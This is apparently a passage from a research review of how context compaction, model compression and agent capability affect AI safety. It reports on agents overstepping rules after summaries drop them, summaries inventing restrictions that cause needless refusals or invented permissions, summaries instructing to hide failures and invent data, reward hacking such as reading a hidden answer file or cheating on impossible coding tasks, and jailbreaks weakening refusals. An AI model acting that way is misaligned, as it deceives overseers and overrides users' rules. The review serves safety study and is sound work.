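Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they were given no rule. Out of 27 episodes, DeepSeek broke it in 16 after compaction and 10 with no rule, while Kimi broke it in 16 and 13. Chance could account for both differences.

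The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. A separate language model read the summaries from five of the models and judged whether each still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. This could reflect some other difference between good and bad summaries, so Chen also edited summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen cut it from the summary and never when Chen put it back.

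This looks like a clear case of forgetting, unlike the inbox experiment. The results may differ because Chen's agents make one decision after compaction, while the inbox agents make many. An agent with a 99% chance of following a visible rule at each decision would usually pass Chen's test, but would break the rule at least once in 13% of sessions with 14 decisions.

Every episode in Chen's test ends with a request that conflicts with the rule, so the 30% is the chance of a violation when such a request is made. Most compactions in ordinary use may never lead to one.

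### The summariser matters more than the agent

Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it, using the five tasks with organisational rules and 15 episodes for each pairing.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had no violations in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of episodes when it continued from DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record came from the summaries it writes, not from caution when a rule is missing. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent, but the table supports only the weaker claim that the summariser matters more. Changing the summariser moves the violation rate by up to 51 percentage points when averaged over agents, and changing the agent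 moves it by up to 26 when averaged over summarisers.

A developer who tests a model with all the rules in its context can therefore miss the problem. The same model may behave well in one product and badly in another that uses a cheaper model to summarize the context.

### Organisational rules and trained norms

The size of the effect also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the five organisational rules, which included a $100 spending limit and a requirement to write emails in English. It raised the rate by only 6 points for four norms that developers train into models, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

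The trained norms are part of the model's parameters, so the agent doesn't need to read them in its context. A model that refuses to disclose the number even without a rule will refuse whether or not its summary kept the rule, so its refusal doesn't show that summaries preserve these norms better.

So the most obviously dangerous actions are the least affected, but training does not prevent all of them. Violations rose by 14 points for deleting data from a production database and by 10 for reading a private access key. Organisational rules can also prevent serious harm, and an agent cannot learn from general training that a particular user wants to approve each deletion, or that a particular company's contracts must stay inside the company.

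### How often rules survive

Chen's results depend heavily on the tight word limit he used to make space in the summaries scarce. When he shortened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few developers would summarise hours of work in 15 words, but the 7% may not reflect normal use either, because his conversations were only several thousand tokens long and much longer ones can lose a rule even with a longer summary. Repeated compaction makes violations more common. In one of his tests, they rose from zero to 78% after four rounds.

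Chen also tested the context managers of existing agent frameworks, with 20 runs each. With DeepSeek as the agent, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph, 95% in LangMem, and 100% in AutoGen, which discards old messages. These are real tools, but the tasks were still artificial, and DeepSeek was one of the two most affected models.

Wang and colleagues tested longer conversations. They inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into 50 conversations each of chat, tool use and online research. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived.

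That average combines very different methods. The six that use less compute, which include keeping only the last five turns, preserved about 6% of the constraints. GPT-5.4 mini, tested with two prompts on conversations of 220,000 tokens, preserved about 50%. With the prompt that has a heading for constraints, it preserved 98% of them in research conversations but only 7% in chats. Each chat joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might reasonably treat a request from the first conversation as no longer applying in the last.

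Compaction also removed constraints that came from real work. Wang and colleagues found 126 constraints in software problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compacted the full records of agents that had worked on those problems. No method kept more than 29% of the constraints. Even so, a model reading the compacted records chose the behaviour that respected the constraint at least 80% of the time. Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation, because many constraints require something the agent might do anyway.

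Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive compression. In the tool-use conversations, calling the rule an important constraint and saying that it applied to the whole session usually helped. In the chats, repeating the rule also helped, but more than about 30 repetitions brought no further gain.

### Long conversations weaken rules before compaction

A model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. In Chen's test, GLM-5.1 always followed the rule in an uncompressed conversation, but that conversation was only 5,900 tokens long. Wang and colleagues tested six constraints in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and let the model respond freely.

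| What the model had in its context | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation, without the rule | 28% |
| Summary of the conversation with the rule | 32% |
| Whole conversation, with the rule | 73% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

Compaction almost cancelled the effect of stating the rule. But the model ignored the rule about a quarter of the time even when it had the full conversation, so using a larger context window to avoid compaction would not solve the whole problem. A short summary with the rule at the end worked better than the full conversation.

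### Compressed attention caches

Software can also compress the context inside the model. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. This store, called the attention cache or KV cache, grows with the conversation, so some systems limit its size by discarding the entries for tokens that seem least important. This changes what information from the conversation the model can use, unlike compressing the model's weights, which changes the model itself.

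Cache compression could remove a rule for the same reason that a summary does. A rule that the model read once and hasn't needed since may look unimportant until it applies. The failure would also be harder to notice. A person can see that a rule is missing from a summary, but after cache compression the rule may still appear in the conversation log even though the model can no longer use it. Chen notes that designers of the cache methods he reviews aimed for accuracy or speed and did not measure whether the methods preserve rules. His own experiments compressed text rather than caches, so they don't measure the size of this effect.

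### Summaries that add rules and permissions

A summary can also contain a rule or permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for such additions in simulated office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger recording which actions the agent could take and which needed approval. Two AI readers compared suspicious summaries with the ledger.

On tasks not used to tune the method, readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. In one example, a colleague approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

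To test whether such sentences matter, Chu returned each task to the moment of compaction and replaced the sentence with meaningless filler. Replacing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Agents with the full history took none. Chu combined these runs after seeing the results, and every reduction came from one model and four task designs. In a later set of 48 runs, unauthorised actions fell only from 17 to 11.

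The planned test found no clear effect from removing restrictions that the summaries had invented. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 when filler replaced the invented restriction. Many of them had earlier asked to act on the wrong document and been refused, and their summaries recorded this as a general need for approval. Removing that sentence still left them without the name of the right document. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, including that name, requests for confirmation fell to 43.

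Chu traced many invented restrictions to a vague line in the agent's instructions saying that some actions need approval. A new line limited this to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On tasks not used in development, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals required by the ledger about as often as before. The fix depends on the rules naming every action that needs approval, which the rules in a real office may not do.

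These results come from small models in artificial tasks, but Chu also cites two reports by OpenAI about summaries its models wrote during training. In one case, an agent followed restrictions it had made up earlier in the same run. In others, the summaries contained instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

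An agent that deletes emails because its summary lost the user's rule is unsafe, but it may still be trying to do the user's task. A model that regularly writes instructions to deceive the people it works for is closer to being misaligned, because limited context doesn't explain why it would add those instructions.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is to store the rules separately and never summarise them. The harness copies each rule word for word into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens in his tests. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. The agents completed 99% of allowed actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full conversation, so pinning did not make them refuse legitimate requests.

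Some frameworks already protect the system message, the part of the context where the developer puts general instructions. When Chen placed the organisational rules there, compaction caused no extra violations, but violations rose by 50 points when he placed the same rules in a user's message and by 45 when he placed them in a memory entry. Yue, however, gave her instruction as an ordinary user, and most users have no access to the system message.

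In Chen's harness, the rules to pin were already identified. In practice, users mention rules in passing, and software has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the harness placed after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. They then asked a model to choose its next action from two options, so guessing would be right half the time.

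| Kind of conversation | Summary alone | Summary and list | Summary and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Research | 54% | 96% | 96% |
| Chat | 54% | 93% | 94% |

The list was weakest at capturing constraints on actions, such as a ban on sending messages without approval, where mistakes matter most. It missed 12% of these, but only 3% of preferences, such as using metric units. The list also only grows, so the harness needs some way to remove rules that a user withdraws, or the agent will keep obeying them.

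Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, so it cannot protect an understanding that built up over a conversation, such as which clients a user prefers to handle personally. Someone can also deliberately manipulate what an agent reads to make its summaries more likely to omit a rule. In Chen's hardest test, such manipulation led to violations in 17% of runs even when the rules were pinned.

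Adding correct information to a summary doesn't always override false information already in it. Chu planted a false permission in some summaries and then appended the true permissions. Agents still took the forbidden action in 42 of 142 runs, compared with 53 without the correction. Replacing the false permission with filler reduced the number to 1. A harness may need to check the summary for errors as well as adding the rules to it.

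A model may not follow a rule even when it is pinned, as the 13 deletions after a restated instruction show. The delete command in that experiment worked without the user's approval. If the harness had blocked the command until the user approved it, no agent could have deleted an email without permission, whatever its summary contained.

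## Do smaller or compressed neural networks behave less safely?

Developers often shrink a neural network to make it run faster or fit on a phone. Quantisation rounds the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to fewer bits each. Pruning removes weights or whole layers. Distillation trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network, which is usually larger. In this section, capacity means the number of weights and the number of bits used to store each one.

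In theory, a smaller network may lose information about rare cases, fail to separate features that share its limited dimensions, or change its output too much when its input changes slightly. In experiments on language models, however, compression sometimes weakens refusals of harmful requests, sometimes strengthens them, and often does neither.

### Rare cases are the first to go

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subgroups are common and most are rare. When a subgroup appears only once among $n$ training examples, memorising that example will probably let the learner get all future cases from the subgroup right. This is useful if the subgroup makes up about $1/n$ of future cases, but gains almost nothing if it hardly ever recurs. The learner can't tell from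 a single example which kind of subgroup it came from, so the best learner memorises both kinds.

Feldman proves that a learner loses accuracy for each such example it doesn't fit:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{best possible error}+\tau\times(\text{one-off examples it gets wrong})$$

The size of $\tau$ depends on how common the subgroups are. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the $i$th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, $\tau$ is about 0.47/50,000. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that fits these examples badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best learner's, which is about 15% with ten classes.

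Memorising takes storage because the rest of the data doesn't predict these labels. Feldman uses this to explain why compression harms less frequent subgroups most. This resembles the agent with too few states, which gives up rare situations first. But the labels themselves take little space. With ten classes, each label needs about 3.3 bits, so 8,500 of them take 3.5 kilobytes, plus whatever the network needs to recognise each case. So the theorem shows that forgetting lowers accuracy, but not that a given network lacks capacity. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

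Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that pruning affects a network's accuracy on some classes of image more than others. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and counted the classes whose accuracy had changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy.

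| Network | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | – |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 90% of weights pruned | 72.6% | 637 |

At the study's 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, so the 16-bit result is unremarkable. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point but significantly affected 170 classes. More of these classes gained than lost relative to the average, but the losses were larger.

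Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that the pruned networks usually labeled differently than the originals did. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. They were hard for the original networks too, which got only 40% of them right. In a study, 85 people judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. They also judged that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the differences caused by pruning therefore involve images with doubtful labels, and may do no harm. The remaining images include unusual cases, which have very little effect on average accuracy even if errors on them are dangerous.

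### Features that share dimensions

Suppose the delivery cart tracks three features (a person, a wet floor and a closed door) but has only two numbers in which to store them. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, with the directions 120° apart. To read a feature, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so

$$\text{person reading}=\text{person}-0.5\times\text{wet floor}-0.5\times\text{closed door}$$

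If only a person is present, at strength 1, the person reading is 1 and the readings for a wet floor and a closed door are both −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If the floor is also wet and the door closed, each at strength 0.6, the person reading drops to 0.4, so a cart that stops only when that reading is above 0.5 would keep driving.

Researchers call this packing "superposition". It lets a network represent far more features than it has dimensions, and it works well as long as few features are active at once. The unwanted contributions to a reading are called "interference". An attacker can look for inputs that activate an unusual combination of features, so that many small unwanted contributions add up.

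Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to name the class with the most evidence. They searched for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer although the right one hasn't changed. They found none in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the attack predicted from the geometry (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

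The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The cart's three evenly spaced features would pass this particular test, because each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus half the total of all three, so interference never changes which reading is highest. Interference can change which reading is highest when there are seven classes in two dimensions.

When Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer before the output from ten dimensions to two in image classifiers with ten classes, the correlation between an attack's predicted and actual effects on the other classes rose from 0.16 to 0.89. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so crowding in that layer, known as superposition, was not their only cause. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial errors, not that it is necessary.

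Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and found that networks with more superposition were usually easier to attack. Conversely, training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They showed only that a second network could reconstruct the internal activity of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also classes the ResNet18 result as evidence from a proxy.

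A wider network has more room for its features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that, under strong superposition, doubling a network's width roughly halves the error from overlapping features. It also finds strong superposition in large language models, so large networks still have some of this error.

Shared features may also explain how harmful behaviour spreads. A language model fine-tuned (further trained) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

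If training strengthens one feature, interference could strengthen others whose directions overlap with it. But a single feature that affects many answers would spread harm even in a network with spare dimensions, so the result doesn't show that crowding is the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also builds on an earlier finding in GPT-4o, which was not a small model when it was released.

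### Robustness may take more parameters than accuracy

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit those examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes many more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions each and a network with $p$ parameters, they show that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

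$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the labels, and $\epsilon$ is how far the network's training error is below that noise. If $d$ is 100, the minimum $L$ is ten times as high for a network with $n$ parameters as for one with $100n$ parameters. Removing three quarters of a network's parameters doubles the minimum $L$.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, small changes in the parameters must cause only limited changes in the output, and the parameters can't be enormous. Second, the labels must contain some noise, and the network must fit the data more closely than it could without fitting that noise. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example.

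The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. Any one smooth function is nearly constant, so its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ such functions, probably none fits unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A network with $p$ weights of $b$ bits can represent at most $2^{pb}$ functions, so its total storage of $pb$ bits limits $\ln N$. By this argument, rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 doubles the minimum $L$, just as removing three quarters of them does.

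Distillation from a larger teacher improves the limit by at most a logarithmic factor. Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the limit, because the theorem then no longer applies. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they call such estimates highly speculative because nobody knows the effective dimension of real images.

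This theorem is about smoothness, meaning how little a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. It could help explain why a small network misreads a road sign with a sticker on it, but it does not concern harmful intent, since a model that helped with every harmful request, however the user phrased it, would be perfectly smooth.

### The same model before and after rounding

Comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself keeps the original training fixed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, did this for six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using a language model to judge whether each copy refused harmful requests. The compression formats whose names begin with Q are common on laptops, while AWQ and GPTQ use sample data to choose how to round the model's weights.

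| Format | Nominal bits | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 |

Mild rounding changed little, but at 4 bits the result depended almost entirely on the method. In nine of the 45 compressed copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points (on a slightly different measure), while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original or improved. A developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

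These nine seem to have lost safety training but not competence. The quality scores are a weak test of competence, though, because they mostly compare an answer with a reference text. For example, one copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gained 8 points in quality, and rounding is unlikely to have made it more capable. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both quality and safety collapsed, which suggests general damage.

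In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) asked whether such changes come from the particular rounding errors or from any disturbance of the same size. The study compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's training, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45% of the time and its 4-bit copy 35%. In a separate test designed to weaken refusals, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

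The Llama copy had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although this comparison was exploratory. Lost competence does not explain the pattern either, because Llama lost the least of the three models by Kaya's measure (how well a copy predicts the original's harmless replies) but changed the most on the jailbreak prompts.

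Kaya then built copies with artificial errors. Shuffled or random errors of the same size increased refusals in some copies and reduced them in others, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse the change in behaviour. With errors half the real size, Llama's competence score barely changed, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. So the specific pattern of rounding caused the change, and using fewer bits does not by itself make a model more or less safe.

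This may be why audits disagree. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters fell by 23 points. Kaya made an AWQ copy of the same model with different software and found no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. The two studies also used different requests. Both found little change with Q4_K_M. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier results for rounding after training as inconclusive, but says that methods which train the model while rounding it tend to weaken safety. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites research in which moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

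Individual answers are less stable than the averages. In Kaya's stress test, an 8-bit copy gave harmful answers at almost the same rate as the original, but for 3% to 10% of the prompts the verdict changed from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe. One newly harmful answer is therefore weak evidence that the copy is less safe overall.

### Rounding the attention cache

Developers can also round the intermediate results in the attention cache without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how many of 320 harmful requests models refused.

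| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 52% | 51% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 72% | 73% | 72% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 64% | 65% | 77% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 34% | 33% | 32% | 18% |

Refusal rates held steady down to 4 bits. They fell sharply at 3 bits in DeepSeek, but only at 2 bits in the other three models. At 3 bits, Llama refused more than before. Responses to individual requests again changed in both directions even where the average held steady. At 4 bits, Mistral stopped refusing about 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before and began refusing about 16 others. The sharp drop at 2 bits could reflect lost competence as much as lost safety training, since a model has to be able to write sensible text to refuse a request clearly.

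### Truthfulness and bias

A compressed model may say false things because it has lost the facts or because it no longer reports them. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) distinguishes these causes by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a quantised model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Prompts that encouraged deception often led the models to assert falsehoods, while honest and neutral prompts gave more stable and accurate answers. The probes worked about equally well with every type of prompt, which means the models still held the information when they answered falsely. This finding alone doesn't show that quantisation made the models less honest, because an uncompressed model can also follow an instruction to lie.

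Results on social bias have no consistent direction either. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses 13 benchmarks and concludes that rounding after training may amplify or suppress bias in unexpected ways. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) modifies the rounding method GPTQ so that it limits stereotypes about gender, race and religion as well as the usual rounding error.

### Pruned models and lost refusals

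Removing whole layers does more consistent damage. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that it made every family of small models tested less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% before the layers were removed and from 29% to 51% afterward.

Developers usually train a pruned model a little more to recover its abilities, and the data they choose determines much of its behaviour. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour, but without them the model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

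The pruned network evidently still had enough capacity to refuse, so it had lost safety training instead. The gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests was about the same with either kind of recovery training (46 and 44 points). This suggests the two versions differed mainly in how readily they refused, and much less in how well they recognised harm.

Pruning can make a model safer if developers choose which weights to remove with that goal in mind. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), a Llama-2 model with half its weights removed resisted 91.6% of attacks without any safety instructions. The full model resisted 90.2% with those instructions. The method did little for Vicuna, another model, which resisted only 6.3% of attacks after pruning. With safety instructions, the pruned Vicuna did worse than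 the original. Indiscriminate pruning works poorly by comparison. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), uniformly removing just 3% of a model's weights made it only modestly safer and cut its usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70.

For agents, losing competence can be a safety problem in itself. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four language models that control household devices, retrained them and tested them on more than 19,500 commands. Models that use all their parameters for every word tolerated a little pruning before deteriorating sharply, while mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, tolerated much more.

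The pruned models lost specific details before they lost the general intention. A model might still try to turn something on but choose the wrong device, which is harmless with a lamp but dangerous with an oven. Heavily pruned models also systematically refused legitimate commands. This damage would look like an improvement on a test that counted only refusals of dangerous commands. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) tests compressed agents more broadly, on planning, tool use and long documents, but these tests also measure competence rather than how often an agent does harm.

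### Distillation often changes the training, not the size

Distillation appears to weaken safety more regularly than mild rounding does. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) took student models that already refused harmful requests and trained them to imitate a teacher model on harmless tasks. The students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that safety systematically declines when developers use distillation to improve reasoning.

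Even distillation intended to improve safety can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that student models trained on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini became easier to jailbreak. Attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that the students copy the wording of a refusal without the reasoning behind it, and that the new training makes them forget some of their earlier training.

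In these before-and-after comparisons, the student has the same number of parameters throughout, so the new training, rather than its capacity, must have made it less safe. Such training can also make some behavior safer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more often (10.5% versus 4.9%), but in one privacy test they leaked personal information less often (50% versus 97%).

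### Compressed copies and models trained small

A student is often much smaller than its teacher, but a difference in safety between them may come from their training rather than their size. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) shows this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and had a stage of safety training on 106,000 labelled prompts. Its distilled students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on about 800,000 of its outputs, and their documentation lists no safety training of their own. If a student refuses less often than DeepSeek-R1, the missing safety training may be the whole reason.

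A model trained small from the start also differs from a large model cut down to the same size. Hooker and colleagues note that, at the time, small networks trained from scratch had not matched pruned ones in accuracy. Size alone therefore does not determine what a network learns, and results from compressed models may not hold for small models in general.

The few comparisons between model sizes measure slightly different things. Kadadekar reports that compression with GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2's refusal rate by 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 21 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model withstood the same compression better, but that doesn't show it was safer beforehand. When *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* tested models without safety training, 22.8% of the main model's answers were unsafe, compared with 24.2% and 15.8% for two larger models. To isolate the effect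 of size, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same data and safety training, then compare how often each one refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones and fails at ordinary tasks.

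## Are more capable agents safer or more dangerous than limited ones?

A limited agent can overlook a danger, but it can also overlook a harmful action that its objective rewards. Suppose, as before, that the delivery cart's reward model wrongly gives a high score to a shortcut through a busy kitchen. A cart that plans only two turns ahead never finds the shortcut and takes an ordinary route, while one that plans six turns ahead finds it and takes it on every trip.

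This protection depends on luck. If the shortcut were two turns away and the best ordinary route took six turns, the cart that plans less would be the one to drive through the kitchen.

In this section, capacity usually means the number of parameters. Capability means how well an agent performs tasks, which depends on its training and tools as well as its capacity. Most recent studies compare models by capability, so they can't isolate the effect of capacity.

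### Larger agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and also scored each agent on the true reward. Their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the simulation.

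For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective included short journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed instead. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and never merged.

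Some made-up figures show how this raises the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 25, so the average rises to 23.75. But the average journey time can rise too. If the car merges, every car takes 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it waits and takes ten minutes, the other 19 take 40 seconds each, and the average is 68 seconds.

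Larger networks didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points, so both the flawed reward and the true one rose.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Longer training on another Riverraid reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward, and more testing in the epidemic lowered it slightly. In these last two cases the flawed reward did not clearly rise, so the agents had not simply found a better way to exploit it. They may have moved between policies that earned about the same flawed reward.

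The abrupt changes make testing difficult, because results from smaller networks are a poor guide to what a larger one will do. The flawed and true rewards were also strongly correlated in most of the tasks, so a designer could not have taken a high correlation as a sign that the reward was safe.

### Reward exploitation in language models

The kitchen shortcut has a parallel in language models. According to the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs, where its evaluator's scores are least reliable. A weaker optimiser would stay closer to familiar outputs.

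*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured how much less models cheat when an exploit is harder to find. Five models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, on a computer that also held a file with the answer. At the easiest of six levels the file was in plain view, and at the hardest it was encrypted and hidden among many folders. Models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Two of them cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other level, so their limits prevented cheating only when the file was at least slightly hidden.

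*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks more often after reinforcement learning trained them to reason. Before that training, they sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks to reach the exploit. The training may also have taught them to look for exploits, so greater ability may not be the only cause.

There is less evidence on the number of parameters. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hack rate of 48% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65% for one with 14 billion. Three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar rates, between 45% and 50%. In earlier experiments, however, Gao and colleagues found that a language model's size made little difference to how badly it over-optimised a reward model.

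Studies that compare models by capability have mixed results. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer on the ordinary versions of the tasks, cheated 54% of the time on one set. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite in long programming projects. It compared each program's results on tests the model could see and on hidden tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller, but still present, for stronger models.

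The two results may differ because *SpecBench* used tasks that a good enough model could complete honestly. Suppose that a model cheats only when honest work fails and it finds a trick:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Can solve an ordinary task honestly | 10% | 90% |
| Finds a trick when it needs one | 30% | 60% |
| Cheats on an ordinary task | 27% | 6% |
| Cheats on an impossible task | 30% | 60% |

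In this example, the stronger model cheats less on ordinary tasks and more on impossible ones, although its willingness to cheat stays the same. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time and noted that models might be cheating on harder tasks than before.

The gap in *SpecBench* also reflects both cheating and lack of skill. A weak model may write code that handles only the tested cases because it can't work out the general solution.

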